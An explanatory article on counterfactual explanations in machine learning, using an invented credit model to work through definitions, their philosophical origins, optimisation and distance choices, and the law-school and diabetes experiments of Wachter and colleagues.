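# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning

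## The loan example and what a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for a machine learning model to reach a different decision. Researchers have proposed such explanations for people whom an automated system has refused credit, rejected for a job interview or placed in a high-risk group. In the best-known example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender turns down a loan applicant because of an annual income of £30,000. The applicant then learns: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

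That sentence describes only how the decision depends on outside facts, such as what the applicant earns. Wachter and colleagues proposed this limit because they thought it extremely hard to convey the internal state of a modern model to a layperson in a useful way. The applicant does not find out how many parameters the model has, how its developers trained it or what it does with anybody else's application.

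### A small credit model

Most systems of this kind are classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes, such as "approve" or "deny". The input consists of features, the values the model uses, such as income or years in the current job. A classifier typically turns the features into a single number, called the score, and the decision depends on whether the score reaches a threshold.

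An invented credit model, far simpler than anything a bank would run, makes these terms concrete:

score = 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job − 3.2

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves at a score of 0 or more. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 2 years in the job. Her score is 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 3.2 = −1.2, so the lender refuses. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.08 to the score, so an extra £15,000 adds the missing 1.2. With an income of 45 and everything else unchanged, her score is exactly 0 and the lender approves.

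The altered copy of her application (45, 8, 2) is a counterfactual. The counterfactual explanation is the statement that this copy has £15,000 more income than her real application. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision, which anyone who can run the model can check.

The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary. Here they are the inputs with a score of exactly 0, and rearranging the formula gives the income that lies on the boundary for any debt and any time in the job:

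income = 40 + 1.25 × debt − 2.5 × years in job

The required income is 45 for this applicant, who has 2 years and a debt of 8, but 35 for someone with the same 2 years and no debt. The £45,000 in the explanation is therefore this applicant's requirement, not a general one.

Eight years in the job instead of two would also have changed the decision, by bringing her score to 0. Clearing her debt would not have been enough, since it would have brought the score only to −0.4. "Refused because of your income" is therefore one of several true explanations. Wachter and colleagues accepted this, and expected that a set of different counterfactual explanations would often help people more than a single one.

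A correct explanation of the refusal has to cover the lender's whole decision rule, which includes the threshold as well as the scoring formula. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish a model's prediction from the decision that an organisation bases on it. A lender may combine the estimated probability of default with costs and benefits, and may lend to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. Suppose the invented lender lowers its threshold from 0 to −0.4. The applicant now needs an income of only £40,000, although neither her circumstances nor the scoring formula has changed.

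### Two definitions

Wachter and colleagues gave their explanations a general form: the model returned score p because variables V had the values (v1, v2, ...). If V had instead had the values (v1′, v2′, ...), with every other variable unchanged, the model would have returned score p′. In the loan case, V contains only income, v1 is 30 and v1′ is 45. The form allows many statements, including unhelpful ones such as that an income of £900,000 would also have secured the loan, so they added that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. The size of a change depends on the measure of distance, which they treated as a separate choice.

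They wanted such statements to help people understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result under the current model. One figure can serve all three purposes. The applicant learns from the £45,000 that her income counted against her, and by how much. If she actually earns £46,000 and the lender has an old payslip on file, she can see that the error decided her case and challenge the decision. If the £30,000 is correct, she knows to aim for an income of £45,000.

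A counterfactual explanation can also serve one of these purposes but not another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagined a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack but would not have warned him if he had been a woman. That explanation may well be accurate, and he might want to dispute a system that works this way, but it is useless as advice on what to do next.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' own definition is stricter about which features belong in an explanation. They first fix a replacement value for each feature, such as the population average. An explanation is then a set of features for which switching all of them to their replacement values changes the decision, but switching only some of them does not. In symbols, let C be the decision system, I the input, c the decision it received, and I′(E) the input after the features in the set E take their replacement values.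 Then E is an explanation if C(I′(E)) ≠ c and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E. They call a set causal if it meets the first condition and irreducible if it meets the second.

Take replacement values of 45 for income, 4 for debt and 6 for years in the job, again invented. The refused applicant's file then gives these results:

| Features switched | New score | Decision | An explanation? |
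|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | Approve | Yes |
| Debt | −0.8 | Deny | No |
| Years in job | −0.4 | Deny | No |
| Debt and years in job | 0 | Approve | Yes |
| Income and debt | 0.4 | Approve | No, income alone is enough |
| Income and years in job | 0.8 | Approve | No, income alone is enough |
| All three | 1.2 | Approve | No, it contains smaller sets that are enough |

The fourth row shows why the definition uses sets. Changing either debt or time in the job alone makes no difference, but changing both is enough to get the loan. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that they were irrelevant.

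The explanations in the table also depend on the replacement values. If the replacement income is 40 instead of 45, switching income alone gives a score of −0.4, so income is no longer an explanation by itself, but every pair of features is. Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the choice of values to developers and domain experts, and acknowledge that it depends on the audience. A manager may be satisfied to hear that an applicant's income was below average, but an applicant who wants to know how to get approved probably won't be. They suggest using the values of similar, successful applicants in her explanation.

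Wachter and colleagues let the values vary and so arrive at an amount, £15,000. Fernández-Loría and colleagues hold the values fixed and identify the features the refusal depended on, excluding any superfluous ones. For an applicant who intends to reapply, the amount is probably more useful. The condition against superfluous features is still a useful check on any counterfactual explanation, since telling her that she needed £45,000 and a smaller debt would be misleading, even though the model would have approved her with both.

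### Where the idea came from

The method predates the loan example. *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a 2011 working paper by Martens and Provost, addressed how to explain why a model had put a text in a particular category. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), drew on a commercial case. Advertisers did not want their brands next to pornography or hate speech, so advertising firms used classifiers to keep ads off such pages, and their operators had to be able to explain why a given page was blocked. These classifiers used tens of thousands to millions of words as features, so a list of all the weights would not have helped anyone.

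Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words such that removing all of them from the document changes its class. For one page that a model had classified as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". The least obvious word, "welcome", makes sense because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Explanations in their tests were often about a dozen words long, a tiny part of the vocabulary.

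Researchers mildly disagree about who deserves credit for the general idea. Wachter and colleagues named Martens and Provost's work as the closest to theirs in machine learning, but held that it was tied to documents and that its search procedure would not easily extend to continuous quantities, or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, called this a mistake, because deleting a word means setting its feature to zero, and zero is only one possible replacement value. They are right about the definition, which carries over to loans almost unchanged. Still, the objection about continuous quantities has some merit, because a procedure with fixed replacement values can establish that an income of 45 would have been enough but does not look for the lowest income that would. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) give a history that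 accommodates both views, in which the explanations began with documents and Wachter and colleagues later generalised them to tables of data.

Expert systems, programs that reason with rules written by people, gave similar explanations before machine learning took over the field. In an example that Wachter and colleagues took from the literature on these systems, the program's explanation for recommending a tax cut is that tax cuts presuppose high inflation and a trade deficit, and that both are present. This amounts to two counterfactuals, that the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, and that it would not have done so if there had been no trade deficit. But a person had to define what counts as high inflation. A counterfactual explanation of a trained classifier covers the whole path from raw input to decision, including steps that nobody wrote down as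 rules.

The name comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential account of when such sentences are true. On his account, a counterfactual is true if, in the possible world most like ours where the if-clause holds, the then-clause holds too. Wachter and colleagues take the phrase "closest possible world" from this account and use it for the smallest change that brings the desired decision.

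Philosophers had already found counterfactual sentences hard to analyse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents two difficulties that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. The first concerns background facts. "Had I struck the match, it would have lit" assumes that there is oxygen, that the match is dry and that there is not too much wind, and it is hard to specify which such facts the speaker holds fixed without arguing in a circle. The second is that adding a condition can reverse the verdict. Had I struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. The same happens with credit models. The lender would have approved the applicant had she earned £45,000, but if she had also owed £20,000, her score would have been −1.2 again. Wachter and colleagues settle the background facts by stipulating that every other variable stays unchanged, which they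 can do because a model, unlike the world, has a finite list of inputs.

Closeness is harder to stipulate. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, notes that philosophers usually define it by weighing different respects of similarity, and asks which weights are right. Wachter and colleagues observe that the long debate over this has produced no consensus. The same problem arises in machine learning when someone asks whether £15,000 more income is a larger change than six more years in the job.

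Wachter and colleagues drew more directly on the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick and others have held that a person who knows p would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues changed the condition so that another fact, q, explains the person's belief in p if the person would not believe p were q false. In their example, someone trusts another person more because that person is a Capricorn. The birth sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether it is deserved. A counterfactual explanation of a credit decision has the same limitation. Even if income had nothing to do with whether people repay, it could still be true that the model would have approved the applicant at an income of £45,000.

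For the mechanics, Wachter and colleagues looked more to the computer scientist Judea Pearl than to Lewis. Pearl works with structural causal models, sets of equations that state how each variable is produced by others. To work out what an action would do, he performs what *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* calls a "mini-surgery", replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. Changing an income from 30 to 45 and rerunning the classifier looks much like this, but the similarity is limited to setting the model's inputs. In Pearl's framework the remaining equations still operate, so a higher income might then reduce the applicant's debt. Wachter and colleagues use no causal model of the applicant's life, so the debt stays at £8,000.

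### Other meanings of the word

In statistics and economics, "counterfactual" usually refers to an outcome that did not happen. If a patient took a drug and recovered, for example, the counterfactual is what would have happened without the drug. Researchers cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient at the same time, so they mostly compare averages across groups. With a counterfactual explanation, one can observe the other outcome directly by running the classifier on the altered application.

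Shmueli and colleagues use an if-then sentence to contrast causal inference with counterfactual explanation. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if", such as a treatment or a policy, and estimate the "then". To produce a counterfactual explanation, one starts with a given "then" (the lender approves) and looks for an "if" that leads to it. In their recruitment example, a causal researcher asks whether race affects the chance of an interview, while a rejected candidate learns that the model would have invited her if her résumé had included Python.

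They also describe counterfactual explanations as resting on correlation, while Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe them as causal. Both descriptions are accurate, because they refer to different things. Changing the income in the file causes the system to change its decision, but the model's weight on income comes from patterns in past data, which need not reflect what makes borrowers repay.

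A third use, in research on discrimination, is the easiest to confuse with counterfactual explanations because it too concerns a classifier and a single person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the person's other features, U the unobserved background factors in a causal model, and Ŷ the prediction. Fairness requires, for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

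P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that Pearl's kind of surgery has set the attribute to a′. The calculation first infers the background factors from what is known about the person. It then sets the attribute to a′ and works out what the person's other features and the prediction would have been.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would alter the decision, whereas Kusner and colleagues change the protected attribute and require the decision to stay the same. The two ideas can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone, without using race, still charges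 that group more, so its prices are counterfactually unfair.

The invented credit model could fail in the same way. It has no feature for race, so no counterfactual explanation can include race. But suppose local employers tend to dismiss members of the applicant's racial group first, and that she would otherwise have been in her job for eight years instead of two. If she had belonged to another group, she would have scored 0 and got the loan. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

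Testing for counterfactual fairness also takes far more knowledge than finding out that the applicant needed another £15,000, which only requires running the model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world, including what a counterfactually different version of the person would be like.

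## Defining and finding the smallest change

For the invented credit model, a line of algebra gives the income at which the lender would have approved the applicant, because the model is a short formula and only one feature varies. Nobody can usefully rearrange the formula of a large neural network, and an explanation may change any combination of features. A developer therefore needs a definition of the smallest change and a procedure for searching for it. Wachter and colleagues obtained both by adapting the method developers already use to train most models.

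### Turning training around

Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions match known answers. In the credit model, the weights are the numbers 0.08, −0.10, 0.20 and −3.2. Suppose a bank has records of past loans. Let xᵢ be one application, yᵢ the correct answer (whether that borrower repaid) and f_w(xᵢ) the prediction of a model with weights w. Training then solves

minimise over w: Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

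where ℓ is the error on one application and ρ is a penalty on the weights, typically on large ones. The applications stay fixed and the weights vary.

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed at their trained values and vary the input instead. The desired prediction y′ takes the place of the correct answer, and a penalty for moving away from the original input x takes the place of the penalty on the weights:

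minimise over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The loss has two terms. The first grows with the square of the gap between the prediction for the altered input x′ and the desired prediction, and is zero when they match. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

The full formula also takes a maximum over λ. If an input's prediction differs from the desired one, increasing λ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so that input cannot be the minimum. When the predictions match, the first term is zero and only the distance counts. The minimum is therefore the closest input that receives the desired prediction.

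In practice, a computer raises λ in steps until the prediction is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the target.

### The search, step by step

*Counterfactual Explanations*, a chapter from an early edition of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the procedure as a recipe, which in slightly expanded form runs:

1. Choose the input x, the desired prediction y′, the tolerance ε and a low starting value for λ.
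2. Pick a random input as the first candidate.
3. Adjust the candidate to make the loss as small as possible.
4. While the candidate's prediction is more than ε away from y′, raise λ and adjust again, starting from the current candidate.
5. Repeat from step 2 with other random inputs, then return the candidate with the lowest loss or the whole list.

For step 3, Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard training algorithm that works out how small changes affect the loss and makes changes that reduce it. They found that any optimiser that could train the model worked about equally well. Later researchers have added quite different search methods.

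The invented model shows how raising λ can bring the score closer to its target. Only income varies, the target score is 0, and each extra £10,000 counts as a distance of 1. If the applicant earns u × £10,000 more, her score is 0.8u − 1.2, and the loss is λ(0.8u − 1.2)² + u. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, when λ is above about 0.52, the loss is smallest when her score is 0.625/λ below the target. When λ is lower, the loss is smallest when her income stays the same.

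| λ | Extra income at the minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | −1.2 |
| 1 | £7,190 | −0.625 |
| 10 | £14,220 | −0.0625 |
| 100 | £14,920 | −0.00625 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the search can stop at λ = 100 and report an income of £44,920. The lender would still refuse her, because her score is just below 0. When the target lies exactly on the decision boundary, as it does here, a small tolerance does not guarantee a valid counterfactual. The developer has to check the decision when the search ends, or aim slightly past the boundary. Aiming for a score of 0.1 gives an income of about £46,170, which is valid but £1,170 more than she needs.

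A target far beyond the boundary causes the opposite problem. Many classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1, and 1 looks like the natural target for an approval. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a counterfactual only has to pass the threshold, typically 0.5, and that pulling the prediction towards 1 encourages needlessly large changes. They replace the squared gap with a hinge loss, which for an approval is

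max(0, 1 − logit(f(x′)))

The logit is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. The penalty falls to zero once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. If the invented lender's score were a logit, a target probability of 1 would favour ever higher incomes as λ rose, whereas the hinge loss would stop falling at £57,500. That is still £12,500 more than the applicant needs, so the safety margin can also make the suggested change larger than necessary.

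Developers also have to choose λ and ε. The lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, from Interpretable Machine Learning, list the lack of a principled way to set λ among the method's limitations, which is why the search raises it by trial. The tolerance ε is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the prediction. The documentation for *create_counterfactual*, a function in the mlxtend software library, gives an example with iris flowers. The model gives one flower almost no chance of belonging to a particular species, and the search aims to raise that probability to 1. With a loose tolerance of 0.3, and λ rising from 0 in steps of 0.1, the search stops at λ = 1.1, where the predicted probability is within 0.296 of the target.

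Sometimes no value of λ is high enough to produce a valid counterfactual, because none exists. In a later edition of the textbook chapter, Dandl and Molnar describe a model with one common and one rare class that might assign every input to the common class. They suggest asking a weaker question, such as what would raise the probability of the rare class from 2% to 10%.

The random restarts deal with local minima, which are candidates that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the credit example, where only income varies, the loss has a single minimum and one run is enough, but a neural network's loss can have many. Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values, keep the best result, and suggest offering the other minima as alternative explanations. More runs make it more likely that the best result is the smallest possible change,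 but they don't prove it.

### Euclidean and Manhattan distance

The two most common choices for d are Euclidean and Manhattan distance. Euclidean distance, or L2, is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. Manhattan distance, or L1, is the sum of the sizes of the changes, like the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets. A change of 3 in one feature and 4 in another has a Euclidean distance of 5 and a Manhattan distance of 7.

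Neither makes much sense on raw features, because the result depends on the units. The credit model counts money in thousands of pounds. In those units, the closest approved application by Euclidean distance has about £1,700 more income, £2,130 less debt and 4.3 more years in the job. If the lender rewrote the model in pounds, its decisions would stay the same, but £1,000 of income would count as a change of 1,000 instead of 1. The closest approved application would then have six more years in the job, with income and debt each changing by less than a penny.

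Wachter and colleagues remove the units by dividing each change by a typical spread of that feature, the median absolute deviation (MAD). For feature j, with a median taken over all the people in the data,

MADⱼ = median of |xⱼ − median(xⱼ)|

and the scaled Manhattan distance is

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £28,000, £32,000, £42,000 and £95,000. The median is £32,000, and the distances from it are £12,000, £4,000, £0, £10,000 and £63,000. The median of those distances, £10,000, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). If the top earner made £950,000 instead, the MAD would still be £10,000, but the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, would jump from about £27,000 to about £368,000. If income changes were measured relative to the standard deviation, one very rich applicant would make everyone else's changes look tiny.

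Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) wrote in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the literature had mostly converged on this combination, and *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still describes MAD scaling as common. However, MAD scaling fails when more than half the applicants share the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. This happens with almost any yes/no feature. For categories such as education level, Mothilal and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts any change as 1. They considered measures based on how frequent each category is, but frequency may be a poor guide to how hard a change is to make, since a new degree is hard to get however many people have one.

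### Why Manhattan distance tends to change few features

Suppose the median absolute deviations (MADs) among the invented lender's applicants are £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and 3 years for time in the job. The refused applicant needs 1.2 more points.

| Change of one MAD | Points gained | MADs needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 more income | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| £4,000 less debt | 0.4 | 3 (but her whole debt is only 2) |
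| 3 more years in the job | 0.6 | 2 |

Under scaled Manhattan distance, changing any feature by one MAD adds 1 to the distance, however much that feature has already changed. Raising income adds the most points per MAD, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. It raises income by £15,000, which gives a distance of 1.5. Spreading the change across features would increase the distance. For example, if the applicant's income rose by 0.1 MADs less, she would lose 0.08 points and need 0.13 MADs more time in the job to make up for them.

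Euclidean distance squares each change before adding them up, so large changes count disproportionately more than small ones. This favours changing every feature a little, in proportion to the points gained by changing that feature by one MAD. The closest counterfactual by scaled Euclidean distance has about £8,280 more income, £1,660 less debt and 1.9 more years in the job. Its distance is 1.11, compared with 1.5 for changing income alone. By Manhattan distance, changing income alone is closer, because its distance is still 1.5 while the spread-out changes add up to 1.86.

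An applicant would probably find "£15,000 more income" easier to understand than three changes at once. Wachter and colleagues chose Manhattan distance partly because it favours such sparse changes. They also had a statistical reason, which applies to people checking their files for mistakes. Suppose that errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which larger errors become exponentially rarer. The likelihood of a combination of errors then falls as its Manhattan distance grows, so the closest counterfactual is the likeliest set of errors that could have caused the refusal. With MAD scaling, however, this argument assumes that the typical error in each feature is proportional to that feature's MAD, even though the variation in income between applicants has little to do with the size of clerical errors in recording it.

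The early edition of the textbook chapter attributes sparsity to the scaled Manhattan distance. In the later edition, Dandl and Molnar object that increasing ten features by 1 gives the same distance as increasing one feature by 10. They are right about the distance, but the search still produces sparsity. Features rarely add exactly the same number of points per MAD, so the search changes the one that adds the most. If the income MAD were £7,500, income and time in the job would each add 0.6 points per MAD, and every mixture of the two would be equally close. A limit on a feature can also force a second change. If the search could not raise income above £40,000, the closest counterfactual would add £10,000 of income and two years in the job.

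A developer who cares most about sparsity could count the changed features directly. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates methods that minimise the set of changed features from methods that allow broader changes as long as the total shift is small. A count alone is too crude for the loan applicant, because £15,000 and £900,000 of extra income would both count as one change.

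The number of changed features is also hard to minimise by gradient descent. Mothilal and colleagues leave this count out of their loss because it is non-convex, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) gives the same reason. Non-convexity cannot be the whole problem, since a neural network's predictions are usually non-convex too. The count is also flat almost everywhere. Reducing an income change from £15,000 to £14,000 leaves the count at 1, so there is no gradient for the optimiser to follow.

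Mothilal and colleagues instead reduce the number of changed features after the search. They restore continuous features that have changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays favourable. This only works if the counterfactual is past the decision threshold by some margin. The scaled Euclidean counterfactual above has no margin because its score is exactly 0, so restoring the debt to £8,000 would result in a refusal again.

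### The choice of scale

Suppose the lender operates in a town where incomes vary less, so that the income MAD is £5,000 instead of £10,000. The scoring formula, the threshold and the applicant stay the same. An extra £15,000 now has a distance of 3, while six more years in the job still have a distance of 2. The closest counterfactual by scaled Manhattan distance now leaves her income unchanged and adds six years.

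Different choices of distance and scale therefore give the same applicant quite different "smallest" changes:

| Distance | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, unscaled, in thousands of pounds | +£1,700 | −£2,130 | +4.3 |
| Euclidean, scaled by MAD | +£8,280 | −£1,660 | +1.9 |
| Largest single change, scaled by MAD | +£6,670 | −£2,670 | +2 |
| Manhattan, scaled by MAD | +£15,000 | 0 | 0 |
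| Manhattan, with an income MAD of £5,000 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

The third row adapts a distance from *P²CE* (2026), which scales by the standard deviation and can measure a counterfactual by its largest change in any one feature. All five counterfactuals bring her score to 0, apart from rounding, and each is the closest by some reasonable-looking measure.

With Manhattan distance, the feature that changes depends on how much income a year in the job is equivalent to in the scoring formula and in the distance. In the scoring formula, a year is equivalent to £2,500. In the distance, it is equivalent to £3,333 when the income MAD is £10,000, and £1,667 when the MAD is £5,000. The closest counterfactual changes income if the distance's figure is higher than the formula's, and time in the job if it is lower. The distance's figure depends only on how spread out the applicants are, not on the formula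 used to decide who gets a loan.

Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with two competing lenders. Each sets its scale from its own training data, and one treats an extra year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of annual income while the other treats it as equivalent to $10,000. The two might therefore give the same person different explanations. Barocas and colleagues call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" to someone who has to act on the result, and would rather base it on how much money, effort or time a change would take that person.

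Other objections concern the use of distance itself. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that distance is symmetric, so going from x to x′ is as far as going back. This does not suit a feature like age, which can only increase, so developers add special rules, such as an infinite distance for impossible changes. The paper also warns that the chosen distance may not match the similarity the model uses.

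The best measure also depends on the type of data and on who will use the explanation. According to the lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, Manhattan distance can be reasonable for tabular data but not for images, and sparsity helps people affected by a decision but not auditors looking for bias. An auditor of the invented lender would learn more from the Euclidean counterfactual because it involves all three features.

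Results averaged over many cases may depend less on the distance measure. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined counterfactuals that language models produced for their own predictions and found a trade-off between validity and closeness. On house-price data, the trade-off remained under scaled Manhattan distance, scaled Euclidean distance and a distance based on the meaning of the text. But a loan applicant receives a single explanation, and the choice of measure may determine whether it mentions her income or her time in the job. A lender that tells her the "smallest change" without saying how it measured size leaves out that choice.

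### Law school grades

Wachter and colleagues encountered the scaling problem in their first experiment. They trained a neural network to predict law students' average first-year grade from their race, their grade average before law school and their entrance exam score. A prediction of 0 represented the average student. For each student, they asked what would have had to be different for the network to predict 0.

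The preprint describes the network as having two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights, to show that even a small model is hard to explain from the inside. But a network with three inputs, two such layers and one output has 521 weights, including the bias terms. A third hidden layer of 20 neurons would bring the total to 941. The discrepancy doesn't affect the experiment.

The first run used unscaled Euclidean distance and let race, coded as 0 or 1 in the data, take any value. For the four students in the preprint, the counterfactuals had race values of −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53, which are meaningless. Wachter and colleagues then clamped race, running the search once with it fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This is practical for one yes/no feature, but each additional one doubles the number of runs.

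Clamping corrected the race values but made the grade averages worse. One student's grade average of 3.9 became 2.6 in the first run and 1.2 in the clamped run. In the version published in 2018, clamping produced grade averages of −1.6, 5.3 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. This happened because unscaled Euclidean distance treats a one-point change in an exam score as equal to a one-point change in a grade average. Exam scores in the data run into the thirties and forties, whereas grade averages differ by a point or two, so a one-point change is small for an exam score and very large for a grade average. Once race could no longer vary, the search put most of the change into the grade average.

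Dividing each feature by its standard deviation solved this. For the student with the 3.9, the new counterfactual had a grade average of 3.8 and an exam score of 32.3 instead of 36.

The published version replaced the preprint's four students with five others and added results for Manhattan distance scaled by MAD. The table shows the clamped counterfactuals, with the grade average first and the exam score second.

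| Prediction | Original | Scaled Euclidean | Scaled Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, black | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, black | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

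Minimizing scaled Euclidean distance changes every student's grade average by 0.1 or 0.2, while minimizing scaled Manhattan distance leaves all five grade averages unchanged, as the loan example would suggest. The Manhattan results also trace part of the decision boundary for white students, along which the required exam score rises steadily from 32.4 at a grade average of 3.7 to 35.8 at 2.4.

The new students also changed the finding about race. In the preprint, Wachter and colleagues noted that the clamped search, coincidentally, never suggested changing race. All four students in the preprint had the same race code, 0. In the published version, the counterfactuals change both black students to white under either scaled distance. By Wachter and colleagues' criterion, the network's predictions for these two students therefore depended on race.

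### Diabetes risk

The second experiment used medical records of women from the Pima, a Native American people. Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1 from features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The preprint lists ten features and the published version lists eight. The counterfactuals had to bring the risk score to 0.5. This time the search used Manhattan distance from the start and kept each feature within the range found in the training data, which rules out values like a grade average of 8.4.

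Each result fit in a single sentence, and these sentences are the same in both versions. The first person would have had a score of 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3 two hours into the test, and the second with a level of 169.5. For the third, two values had to change, glucose concentration to 158.3 and insulin level to 160.5. The scores were 0.51 instead of the target of 0.5 because of the tolerance.

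Wachter and colleagues compared these sentences to the thresholds that doctors already use, such as a body mass index of 40 for morbid obesity. Unlike those thresholds, which are the same for every patient, a counterfactual depends on the rest of the person's record, so the first two people's sentences give different insulin levels. But the sentences leave out the person's current value, so without her own record, the first person cannot tell whether 154.3 is higher or lower than her actual level, or by how much.

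## How much work the method takes to implement

Wachter and colleagues found these counterfactuals with little more than an ordinary training algorithm. Dandl and Molnar describe the method as relatively easy to implement. They say a developer needs a loss function, an optimiser from a standard software library and the model's prediction function, which takes an input and returns an output. A company can let outsiders call that function over the web, which supports explanations without disclosing the company's model or data. The same search also works on systems that use handwritten rules instead of machine learning.

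Finding a counterfactual can take little work, as the example of the invented lender shows. Suppose the refused applicant can query the model and see its outputs but not its parameters (black-box access). She tries an income of £60,000, which the model approves, so the income she needs lies between £30,000 and £60,000. Each further query at the midpoint halves that range, and after nine of them she knows the figure to within £60.

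Ten queries are enough because only income varies. Trying every combination of 100 values for each of the three features would take a million queries. Larger problems need a more selective search, and which search method to use depends on the type of model and how much of it the developer can see.

### Five ways to search

Some methods need the complete internals of a model, some need its gradients, and others need only its prediction function, according to lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich.

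Gradient search, which Wachter and colleagues used, follows the slope of the loss downhill. It requires access to the gradients of a differentiable model, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work on decision trees. A tree sorts applicants by thresholds, such as whether their income exceeds £40,000, and gives the same output to everyone in the same group. Raising an income from £30,000 to £31,000 usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so the only slope left in the loss comes from the distance term, which pulls the candidate counterfactual back to the original application. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, have the same problem. Dandl and Molnar mention Nelder-Mead, an optimiser that works without gradients, but flat predictions give it little guidance too.

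Categorical features cause a similar difficulty because gradient-based search needs intermediate values, and there are none between renting and owning a home. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each value of race, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of categorical features grows. Dandl and Molnar calculate that six features with ten levels each would take a million runs.

Random and evolutionary searches need only the prediction function, although some also use data to judge which candidates are realistic. The random method Growing Spheres samples points in a sphere around the original input and expands or contracts the sphere until it finds a nearby point with the desired decision. An evolutionary search starts with a group of randomly altered copies, favours the better ones, combines them in pairs, makes small random changes to the offspring and repeats. For the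 refused applicant, one copy might have an income of £50,000 and a second might have eight years in the job. Averaging them gives an income of £40,000 and five years in the job. If a random change lowers the income to £38,000, the model still approves the application, with a score of 0.04. The new copy is also closer to her real application than either parent, measured by scaled Manhattan distance.

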